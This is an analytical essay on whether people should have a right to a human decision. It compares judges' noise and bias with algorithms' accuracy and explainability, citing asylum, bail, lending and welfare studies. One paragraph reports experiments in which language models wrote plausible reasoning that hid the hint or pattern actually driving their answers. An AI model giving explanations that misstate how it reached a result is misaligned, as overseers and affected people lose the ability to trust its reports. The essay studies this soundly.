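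Asylum judges' grant rates varied widely, even for applicants of the same nationality. One Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombians and another to 88%. In New York, the rates for Albanians ranged from 5% to 96%. If the two Miami judges saw equivalent cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 of every 100 Colombians. If each claim also has one right answer, one of the judges was wrong in every disagreement, so their error rates must average at least 41%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

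Across the Los Angeles, Miami and New York courts, about a third of the judges were outliers, meaning that their asylum grant rates were more than 50% above or below their own court's average. The 50% is relative to that average, so a Miami judge who granted 38% of claims was an outlier because the court's average was 23%. None of the four judges analyzed in Baltimore or the four in Orlando was an outlier. Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues warn that an outlier is not necessarily wrong, since a generous judge may be deciding well among judges who are too strict.

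In 2008, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found large differences between judges even after controlling for factors that could make some judges' cases weaker, such as nationality and whether the applicant had a lawyer. In 14 of the 19 courts it studied, people who had applied on their own initiative had at least four times better odds with the most generous judge than with the strictest.

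Asylum grant rates still differ widely between judges in the same court. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports rates from 4.8% to 97.1% among San Francisco judges over the six years to August 2025, and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These newer figures combine all nationalities, so differences in caseload probably explain part of the variation.

Asylum cases are unusually hard to decide because the judge often has little to go on except the applicant's own story. Disability benefit decisions are closer to the routine ones Huq has in mind. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) compared US disability examiners who received claims more or less at random. They estimated that for 23% of applicants, the initial result depended on which examiner got the file. That is still a lot of people, but the choice of examiner mattered far less than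 the choice of judge did in Miami's asylum cases.

### Do judges lean against some groups?

Differences between judges are noise. Researchers studying bias have to look for errors that fall more heavily on one group. Jeffrey Rachlinski and colleagues (2009) tested 133 American trial judges with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person pairs Black and white faces with good and bad words. About 87% of the white judges and 44% of the Black judges showed a preference for white people.

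The judges then decided imaginary cases. Before some cases, which didn't state the defendant's race, the researchers flashed words associated with Black Americans on a screen too briefly for the judges to notice. Judges who had shown a preference for white people tended to choose harsher sentences after those words appeared. When the file stated the defendant's race, white judges convicted Black and white defendants at similar rates. Rachlinski and his colleagues concluded that judges can correct for their biases when they are motivated enough.

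David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2018) studied bail in Miami and Philadelphia, where defendants come before judges more or less at random. They looked at borderline defendants, whom a lenient judge would release and a strict one would hold. If judges applied the same standard to everyone, police would later rearrest borderline white and Black defendants at the same rate. But the rate was more than 20 percentage points higher for the white defendants, so judges had been releasing white people at levels of risk that would have kept Black people in jail. Part-time and inexperienced judges were the most biased.

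A right to a human decision would leave decisions to judges like these. Their flaws alone do not make software the better choice, because it can inherit the same bias from its data. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, is optimistic about algorithms but accepts that they can perpetuate discrimination when their inputs or the outcomes they predict already reflect it.

### The parole judges and their lunch

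The most famous evidence of human inconsistency is among the weakest. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) recorded 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. Most were on parole requests, and each took about six minutes. Two food breaks divided the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and his colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easiest answer, which is to leave the prisoner where he is.

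This inference works only if the order of the cases is unrelated to their merits. For *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed lawyers, officials and a parole judge, examined another 227 decisions, and found that the order was not random. The board tried to finish one prison's cases before each break and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. These prisoners made up about a third of the cases and won 15% of the time, against 35% for those with a lawyer. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern survived when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Chatziathanasiou (2022) points out in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that they did not report whether the pattern shrank.

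Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never got tired could produce much the same pattern. Granting a request took 7.4 minutes on average, while refusing one took 5.2. A judge who wants to stop for lunch on time will avoid starting a case that looks long. In Glöckner's simulation, 12% of the cases that deserved a grant could be finished in the last five minutes before a break, compared with 46% of those that deserved a refusal. The last rulings before a break are therefore mostly refusals, and the postponed grants come just after it.

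Glöckner's explanation assumes that someone can guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and his colleagues say the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Without that foresight, Glöckner could reproduce a decline only by leaving out the last 5% of the data, as the original analysis did, and adding a slight correlation between successive rulings. Chatziathanasiou concludes that there is no hungry-judge effect. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, which leaves open how much of the decline, if any, comes from fatigue. Coglianese cites the fall from 65% to zero in his list of human faults without mentioning the critics, and Chatziathanasiou finds the same omission throughout the writing on AI in law.

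Evidence that weather affects judges' decisions is also mixed. Chatziathanasiou cites a study in which US immigration judges made fewer favorable decisions on warmer days, and a reanalysis of a larger sample that did not find the effect. *Heat and law enforcement* (2024) reports that on days averaging above 90°F, American courts dismiss just under 5% fewer cases and impose about 6.5% more confinement. Even if that is right, the weather affects an asylum seeker's chances far less than which judge hears the case.

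### Measuring noise, and adding it to bias

Comparing grant rates reveals only some of the inconsistency, because two judges who each grant 40% of claims may disagree about which claims to grant. To detect this, researchers have to give several professionals the same file, a procedure that Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call a noise audit in their book *Noise* (2021). At one insurance company, they had underwriters price the same policies independently. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55% of the average of the two prices.

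*Noise* also discusses a study from 1981 in which 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 imaginary defendants. The average was seven years in prison, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average. They all agreed on whether to send the defendant to prison in only 3 of the 16 cases. Part of the noise came from judges who were harsher across the board. About as much came from judges reacting differently to particular defendants, which a comparison of average sentences would not reveal. (Congress later introduced sentencing guidelines; "Does human review remove errors or add them?" covers what happened when they stopped being binding.)

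Kahneman and his co-authors combine noise with bias using a standard formula from statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence for some crime is 24 months, and half the judges would give 21 months while the other half would give 33. The judges average 27 months, so their bias is 3 months. Each is 6 months away from that average, so their noise, measured as a standard deviation, is 6 months. The formula gives a mean squared error of 3² + 6² = 45. We get the same answer directly from the errors, which are 3 months for the lenient half and 9 months for the harsh half, because their squares, 9 and 81, average 45.

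The formula holds in general because each judge's error is the difference between the judge's sentence and the average sentence, plus the difference between the average sentence and the right one. Squaring this sum gives the square of each difference plus a cross term, which averages to zero over all the judges because the deviations above the average cancel out those below it.

A rule that always gives 29 months has no noise and a bias of 5, so its error is 25, compared with 45 for the judges. The rule does much better even though it is more biased. Any rule that is wrong by the same amount every time would beat these judges as long as that amount is less than 6.7 months, the square root of 45. This is the argument from inconsistency, that a mediocre rule can make smaller errors than less biased people who disagree with each other.

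The example favors the rule, though, because squaring the errors makes a few large ones count for more than many small ones. Someone who cares only about excess time in prison might add up the months instead. By that measure the judges are slightly better. Among 100 defendants, they impose 450 excess months, all on the 50 people who get a harsh judge, while the rule imposes 500, five on each person.

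Real rules also rarely err by the same amount in every case. A rule that ignores an important fact might sentence half the defendants to 8 months too many and the rest to 8 months too few. It would give identical files the same sentence and have no bias on average, but its mean squared error would be 64, higher than the judges' 45.

*The Misuse of Algorithms in Society* (2023) argues, in a reply to Sunstein, that software can be noisy too. Its inputs can contain random measurement errors, and some systems can return different outputs for the same input. Language models, for example, usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file can get different answers on different runs.

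People can also reduce their own noise. Averaging the sentences of three judges who decide independently divides the noise² term by three, which lowers the error to 9 + 12 = 21, less than the rule's. Laqueur and Copus, in *Machines Finding Injustice*, propose a cheaper method, which is to train a model to predict how a court usually rules and send the decisions furthest from its predictions for review. A person would still decide every case. Evidence of noise is therefore a reason to control it, and replacing the judge is only one way to do so.

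### When every decision-maker makes the same mistake

Noise can help a person who has been judged wrongly, because the next decision-maker may not repeat the mistake. That second chance disappears when every employer uses the same program, as in Cen and Raghavan's example of the five recruiters. Researchers call this reliance on a single system algorithmic monoculture.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) found that a shared program can do harm even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their mathematical model, two employers hire in turn from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants using its own recruiter or a slightly more accurate program. Each employer does better with the program, whatever the other one does. Yet when both use it, they can end up with worse workers overall than if both had kept their recruiters. If the program overrates someone,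 it does so for both employers, whereas two recruiters would judge the applicant independently.

Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems that classify images, speech and text. They found that all the systems got the same case wrong more often than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. Separately built programs can make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learn from similar data.

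The value of a second chance depends on whether there is a second decision-maker. OQ could apply to another bank, but a Colombian in Miami is randomly assigned one judge and cannot pick another, so the differences among judges only make his outcome depend on luck. Huq limits his argument to decisions by the state, which are often decisions no one else can make, so monoculture is a stronger objection to automating private lending and hiring than to his argument. It still has some force against him, because an agency may assess the same person many times. A program that wrongly flags a claimant's irregular earnings as fraud may do so at every renewal, while a new official might see nothing wrong.

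People do not always make independent mistakes either, especially when they work for the same government. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that US immigration judges denied 94% of asylum claims in June 2026. The Trump administration had replaced many of the judges, but of the 130 who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters also denied a larger share at the end than at the beginning, with an average rise of 33 percentage points. The mix of claims may also have changed, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the denials were wrong. But consistency is worth little by itself, because as judges come closer to denying everyone, they disagree less while turning away more of the people who deserve asylum.

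The argument from inconsistency is strongest where a single body decides many similar cases and the person affected cannot go elsewhere. Defenders of the right cannot then present a human decision as protection against arbitrary treatment, because the choice of official is itself arbitrary. It is harder to show that software would do better. Researchers can measure noise by comparing officials with one another, without knowing the right answer, so the evidence for it is good. To measure bias, or the total error of a rule, they need to know the right answer. Nobody knows which Colombian asylum seekers would have faced persecution at home, but courts find out which released defendants commit new crimes, which allows a direct test of judges against algorithms (see "Do automated decisions contain fewer errors?").

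## Are human decisions easier to explain than automated ones?

People often object that automated decisions come from a black box, so nobody can say why an application was refused. This would be a good reason for a right to a human decision if human decisions came with explanations that applicants could understand and dispute. Coglianese and Lai answer that human decision-making is itself "far from transparent". Huq adds that other people's minds are as much black boxes as machine-learning tools.

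The phrase "black box" covers several problems. An organization may know how it reached a decision but keep it secret. The process may be so complex that even the people who built it cannot follow it. Or the decision-maker may give a clear reason that was made up afterwards and had nothing to do with the outcome.

### Secrecy and complexity

*What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes a case in which a company kept the grounds for a decision secret. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident in 2015 left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The manager of her building screened him with CrimSAFE, a program that the company CoreLogic sells to landlords. According to the report, Mikhail had a disqualifying criminal record, but CoreLogic told neither the manager nor the family what the record was. No court had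 ever convicted Mikhail of a crime, but the manager turned him down.

A human formally made that decision, but he could explain no more of it than the program did. Huq argues that secrecy is not unique to machines, because firms also use contracts, such as non-compete clauses, to stop employees' knowledge from spreading. The comparison is loose, since a non-compete clause does not prevent a lawyer from questioning the employee in court. But firms choose to keep these secrets, and a law can make them stop. Arroyo needed to see the record more than she needed a different manager.

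Complexity is harder to remove by law. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) explain in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that a neural network learns its own method during training, so neither the developer nor the operator knows in advance what rules it will apply to a new case.

One remedy is to explain the model with a simpler one. A tool called LIME repeatedly makes small changes to the facts of a case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula yields a short list of the facts that counted most. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that if the simple formula always matched the original model, nobody would need the original, so the formula must be wrong somewhere. Rudin prefers models that people can understand directly. Huq points out that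 designers can choose such models, although Zerilli and colleagues think they tend to perform worse.

A loan officer's brain is no easier to inspect than an automated system, and a scan of it would be useless to OQ. The officer can explain the decision in words, so it matters whether such explanations are true.

### Do people know why they decided?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the far-right pair over the far-left pair by almost four to one, but none mentioned its position when they explained their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost all denied it.

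Another of their experiments more closely resembles an official meeting a claimant. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those who saw the cold version said these traits had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made them dislike the traits. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant might, just as sincerely but wrongly, blame her vague answers.

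Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. Their experiments therefore show that people can misreport their reasons, but not how often they do. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics have misread the stocking study by looking for the wrong thing in introspection. Perhaps a shopper correctly reported that the last pair felt softest, without knowing that its position made it feel that way. Her report would then be true but incomplete. A report like that would not be enough for an applicant with a foreign accent, who needs to know why her answers *seemed* vague.

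Later researchers caught individuals giving reasons for choices they had not made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for choosing the wrong face with as much confidence and detail as for their real choices, and some cited features that only the wrong face had.

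In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to fill in a questionnaire about their moral opinions, then secretly reversed two of the statements. For example, someone who had opposed government surveillance of e-mail now appeared to support it. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of the view they had just expressed.

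Recent research suggests that people know their own choices better than the earlier studies implied. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, repeated the swaps while measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps even when participants said nothing, and participants later identified swaps they had let pass. The samples were small, with 64 people in two experiments. If the finding holds, people will politely defend a choice they know they did not make, so the reasons an official gives in a refusal letter may still not be the real ones.

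Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic, and then say how much each feature had counted. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The average correlation was at least 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, but it was 0.57 when people chose between movies. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all those choices.

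In that study, every factor that could matter was on a list, and nobody had a motive to hide anything. A loan officer can probably say fairly accurately how much income and debt counted in his decision. He is much less likely to know, or admit, that an applicant's accent affected it, which is the fact a discrimination claim would depend on.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that critics expect more of software than of people. When a judge explains a sentence, we accept an account of what she believed and was trying to achieve, without asking how her brain produced the decision. They argue that automated decisions should be explained in the same practical way. They criticize a 2018 report in which a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that no AI system should substantially affect a person's life unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation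 of its decisions. If "full" means an account of inner workings, human officials could not meet that standard either.

They do support a legal right to an explanation and dispute only its form. For instance, a car insurer could tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that equal transparency would not be enough. Hill argues that human judgment goes wrong in familiar ways that vary little from person to person, while each new model may make its own kinds of mistakes and discriminate in new ways. This is a good reason to test a model before relying on it, but a weaker reason to prefer a human decision, since familiarity with human judgment would not have helped a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami work out whether his judge was strict or generous.

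### Rerunning a refusal

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that software can be more open to scrutiny than people. They accept that nobody can tell what a complex algorithm will do by reading its code, but a tester can run it, change one fact and run it again to see whether the result changes. No court can test a loan officer this way, because the officer would remember the applicant and know that someone was checking.

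Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is 11% or more, and its program gives an applicant 14%. She earns €30,000, has four credit cards and moved house eight months ago. A tester reruns her file with different facts:

| Change to the file | Estimated risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | Refusal |
| Sex: female to male | 14% | Refusal |
| Credit cards: four to two | 12% | Refusal |
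| Income: €30,000 to €33,000 | 12% | Refusal |
| Two cards and €33,000 | 10% | Loan |
| Time at address: eight months to three years | 9% | Loan |

A woman who was denied a loan would have received it if she had not moved recently. She would also have received it if she had two fewer credit cards and a slightly higher income, although neither change would have been enough alone. A lender that mentions only the move is being honest but leaves out the explanation she could act on.

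If the program never receives an applicant's sex, changing it cannot affect the score, but the program may still disadvantage women through some other fact. For example, it may give recent movers lower scores, and women in the area may move house more often. To find out, the tester has to compare results across many applicants and check whether recent movers default more often. Kleinberg and colleagues would then trace any gap to its source, which might be the outcome the designers chose to predict, the facts they gave the model, the past cases it learned from, or a real difference in circumstances that the lender did not create.

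Researchers can run a rougher version of this test on people. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. This is strong evidence about employers in general, but it can't show whether a particular applicant missed out on an interview because of her name.

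Software's advantage depends on whether outsiders can examine it. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organizations to store all of an algorithm's components, including its training data, and make them available for testing. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect. A vendor that will not tell a landlord what is in a tenant's record is unlikely to volunteer its model for an audit (see "What could the law guarantee instead?").

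### Reasons that someone has to defend

People also want explanations so that they can challenge decisions. Suppose an official refuses a woman housing benefit, saying that her savings exceed the limit, and she can prove that the money belongs to her sister. A tribunal can question the official and reverse the refusal. Even if he actually refused her because he disliked her, he has to defend the reason he gave, so that reason can protect her even though it didn't cause the decision.

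Peters adds that people tend to stick to the reasons they give. An official who has said that a recent move counts against applicants will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant who has recently moved the same way. LIME's account of a model does not change how the model decides later cases. Peters concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and allows that automated ones may be more transparent overall.

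Zerilli and colleagues doubt that accountability is a reason to prefer human decision-makers. We threaten officials with dismissal or disgrace because they have motives to behave badly, and machines have none. But the organizations that use machines do have such motives, such as the revenue that MiDAS brought Michigan's unemployment agency, so somebody has to be accountable for the program.

But that person need not have decided the case. A law could require an agency to state a reason for every automated refusal, defend that reason before a tribunal, and lose the case if the reason is false. Human reasons are also harder to challenge than they seem. Zerilli and colleagues note that appeal courts usually defer to a trial judge's view of which witnesses to believe.

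### When software writes the reasons

Language models can now produce a page of reasons as easily as a score. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI service draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would check and sign each ruling, and the time per ruling would fall from three hours to five minutes. Courts there are not allowed to substitute their own judgment for the referee's, so a factual mistake the referee missed could be very hard to undo.

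Pasquale thinks a responsible human should work through the arguments and give the reasons, not just check the facts. He cites *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case in which judges held that a minister had to consider people's submissions himself and could not rely on someone else's summary. He would make exceptions for simple matters, such as a ticket from a red-light camera. Whether a sound reason loses value when no person thought of it is partly a question about dignity (see "Can an automated decision respect a person's dignity better than a human one?").

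A more practical worry is that the model's reasons may not describe how it reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but an agency still cannot assume that the reasons in a draft ruling produced the result.

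As in the stocking study, the researchers in these experiments controlled an influence and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Anyone with access to a model can repeat this check on a real case. A tester could remove a claimant's nationality from the file and have the model draft the ruling again. The tester would need to run each version many times because the model's output varies randomly, and the agency would need to keep the exact model it had used.

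Huq wrote in 2020 that a predictable and stable difference between people and machines is "hard to discern", a more careful claim than that of those who see no transparency gap, with whom he often sides. Two differences are now easier to see. One favors software, which is easier to test for hidden influences, provided the tester has access to it. The other favors people, because software's explanations deserve less trust than they tend to get. Huq observed that we understand other people well enough for daily life without seeing inside their heads. We learned to do that by living among people. We have no such history with models, but their fluent explanations can lead us to trust them just as much.

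### What the EU Court of Justice requires

The Court of Justice partly settled what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had rated her credit too weak using an automated assessment. She asked how it had reached that result. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

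The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is what the rerun of the loan file provides. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see. A national law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

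This duty applies to automated decisions. A loan officer who reads an applicant's file himself and turns her down owes her no such explanation under Article 15, so a right to a human decision could leave her knowing less about why the bank refused her.

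## Do automated decisions contain fewer errors?

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with simple formulas for more than seventy years, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies in which experts and formulas had predicted the same outcomes. These outcomes were success in education and training, return to crime, and recovery from mental illness. In all but one study, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate.

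Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* distinguishes two ways of combining the same information. An expert can form an impression from it, perhaps after talking with colleagues, or a formula can give each fact a fixed weight and add up the results. The information can include an interviewer's ratings, so people can still collect the evidence even if a formula makes the decision.

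*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts with formulas in predicting health and human behavior, including psychiatric diagnosis, parole, college grades and job performance. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many of the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Equal accuracy may be enough for a government that wants to save money, but it gives the person affected no reason to prefer the formula. The experts were also mostly people like psychologists and doctors, not officials deciding whether someone met a legal test.

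In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that ordinary people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants weren't told after each answer whether they were right. Judges usually don't get that feedback either. For example, a judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether he would have come back to court.

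A tool can outperform people and still be a rather weak predictor. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on criminal courts, cites an analysis of six tools that American courts use before trial. When one released defendant who got into trouble is compared with one who didn't, these tools give the first a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

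### The New York bail study

The best-known comparison between an algorithm and working officials is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). Its data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whom a judge could either release or hold before trial. The judges released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released later missed a court date. New York law allowed bail judges to consider essentially only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. This made a fair comparison easier than it would be for sentencing, where judges also consider punishment and deterrence.

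The researchers trained a model to estimate each defendant's risk of missing court from the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. The model consists of many small decision trees, each built to correct the mistakes of the trees before it. They then tested it on cases it had not learned from, using a rule that ranks defendants by estimated risk and releases the safest first until it has released as many people as the judges did. The rule therefore changes who is in jail but not how many.

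Only released defendants can miss court. Suppose a judge jailed one man for making threats in the courtroom that the file doesn't mention, and released another man with an identical file. If the researchers assume that the jailed man would have behaved like the released one, they will underestimate his risk, and a rule that releases him will look better than it is. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

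Kleinberg and his colleagues partly solved this problem by using differences between judges. The courts assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, lenient judges release 90, of whom 18 miss court, and strict judges release 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers take the 90 released by lenient judges and count the ten whom the model rates riskiest as jailed. If eight of those ten had missed court, then ten of the remaining 80 missed court, compared with 15 of the 80 released by strict judges. This comparison uses only outcomes that the courts observed.

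But it can only test what happens when the model jails more people. No one knows how defendants jailed even by lenient judges would have behaved if released, and the study's main estimates involve releasing some of them. The researchers estimated their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files. They then repeated the calculation under more pessimistic assumptions about what the judges had known, and the gains shrank but did not disappear.

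In the main simulation, the rule reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. It could instead jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" in New York mostly means missing court. Out of 1,000 typical defendants, the judges would jail about 264, and about 112 of the others would miss court. The rule could reduce the number who miss court to about 84, or the number jailed to about 153. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the rule could also reduce violent crime, and that it could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

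Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges released defendants with an estimated risk of 75% almost as often as defendants with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from every level of risk, rather than jailing the next riskiest defendants. The judges also gave the current charge too much weight, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and jail low-risk people accused of serious ones. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. It learned how to weigh the facts from those decisions, so its advantage probably came from applying the judges' standards more consistently.

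A later study of the same data reached a more cautious conclusion. The economist Ashesh Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing their decisions with a model's in the cases where they made those mistakes improved the results. Whether replacing every human decision improved the results depended on how one weighed the harm of jailing people against the harm of releasing them.

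### One judge in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reached a conclusion much less favorable to algorithms. The researchers ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. In a random half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool that uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal record. The trial mainly tested whether the advice helped the judge (see "Does human review remove errors or add them?"), but the researchers also worked out how the tool would have done alone.

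The tool never decided a case, so the researchers had to infer how it would have performed from its disagreements with the judge. In 195 of the cases decided without advice, the judge released a person from whom the tool would have demanded cash, and the researchers could see how those people behaved. In another 89, the judge demanded cash and the tool would not have, so the researchers could not see how those people would have behaved without that demand. They calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had, given those gaps, and used the other half of the trial to narrow the range.

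Even on the assumption most favorable to the tool, it would have produced more false positives alone than the judge did, demanding cash from more people who would have behaved well without it. There was no clear difference in false negatives. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was given the same facts, and its decisions were also too harsh (for language models as judges, see "Does the case extend to decisions that need moral or legal judgment?").

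Whether the judge did better overall than the tool depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When the outcome was violent crime, the judge did better if an unnecessary demand for cash counted at least 0.35 times as much as a release that led to violence. When the outcome was a missed court date, an unnecessary demand for cash had to count at least 1.63 times as much as a release that led to one. If those two mistakes count equally, neither the judge nor the tool was clearly better. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, for either outcome.

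### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies tested very different algorithms. The New York model was trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases and could detect complicated patterns. The PSA is closer to a checklist. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its designers seem to have estimated the weights with an ordinary statistical model and rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier. A second formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, based partly on how much risk the county will accept.

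That second formula probably matters most. Without advice, the Wisconsin judge demanded cash from 25% of people. Following the tool in those same cases would have meant demanding it from 37%. Demanding cash much more often usually means demanding it unnecessarily more often. The New York researchers avoided this problem by making their rule release exactly as many people as the judges did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. The PSA might have done better with a more lenient cutoff, but defendants in Dane County would have faced the one the county chose.

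The two studies also compared algorithms with different human decision-makers. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the Wisconsin result rests on one judge's record. That judge may have been unusually good, and one judge's record cannot show disagreement between judges. The New York researchers compared the algorithm with a whole court, including its inconsistency, which a formula removes. Defendants who could choose their judge might do well to choose a person, but a right to a human decision does not give them that choice.

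Neither study tested an algorithm that decided real cases alone. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the system it would replace. If New York had adopted the rule, lawyers might have argued cases differently and police might have changed the charges they brought. The bail research gives good reason to think that a carefully built model can predict who returns to court better than the average judge, but much less reason to expect this of any tool a county might buy.

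### Loans, jobs, scans and welfare

For OQ, the most relevant comparison is in lending. Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams (2025) studied an American car lender that randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans had a 6.8% lower default rate and earned 10.2% more profit. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complicated ones, the opposite of what defenders of human judgment tend to expect.

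But a lender mainly learns about one kind of mistake, which is lending to people who default. It never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid. A wrongful denial of the kind OQ might have suffered doesn't appear in the default rate, so the experiment shows that the algorithm made better loans but is weaker evidence about whether it made fewer unfair refusals.

In hiring and medicine, the best recent experiments kept a person in the decision. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then decided whom to hire in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were more likely to still be in the job a month later. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) studied breast cancer screening in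 a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with a similar number of false alarms. These are strong results for using AI to collect or read evidence, but neither experiment compared a machine's decision with a person's.

Amsterdam spent years developing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and took unusual care to make it fair. Early tests showed bias against migrants, which the developers corrected. But when the city tried the model on live applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, according to 2025 reporting by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, without being better at finding the applications that needed it. The city dropped the model.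 Test data can differ from the cases a model later receives, and Amsterdam discovered this only because it ran a trial before relying on the model.

### Michigan's fraud system

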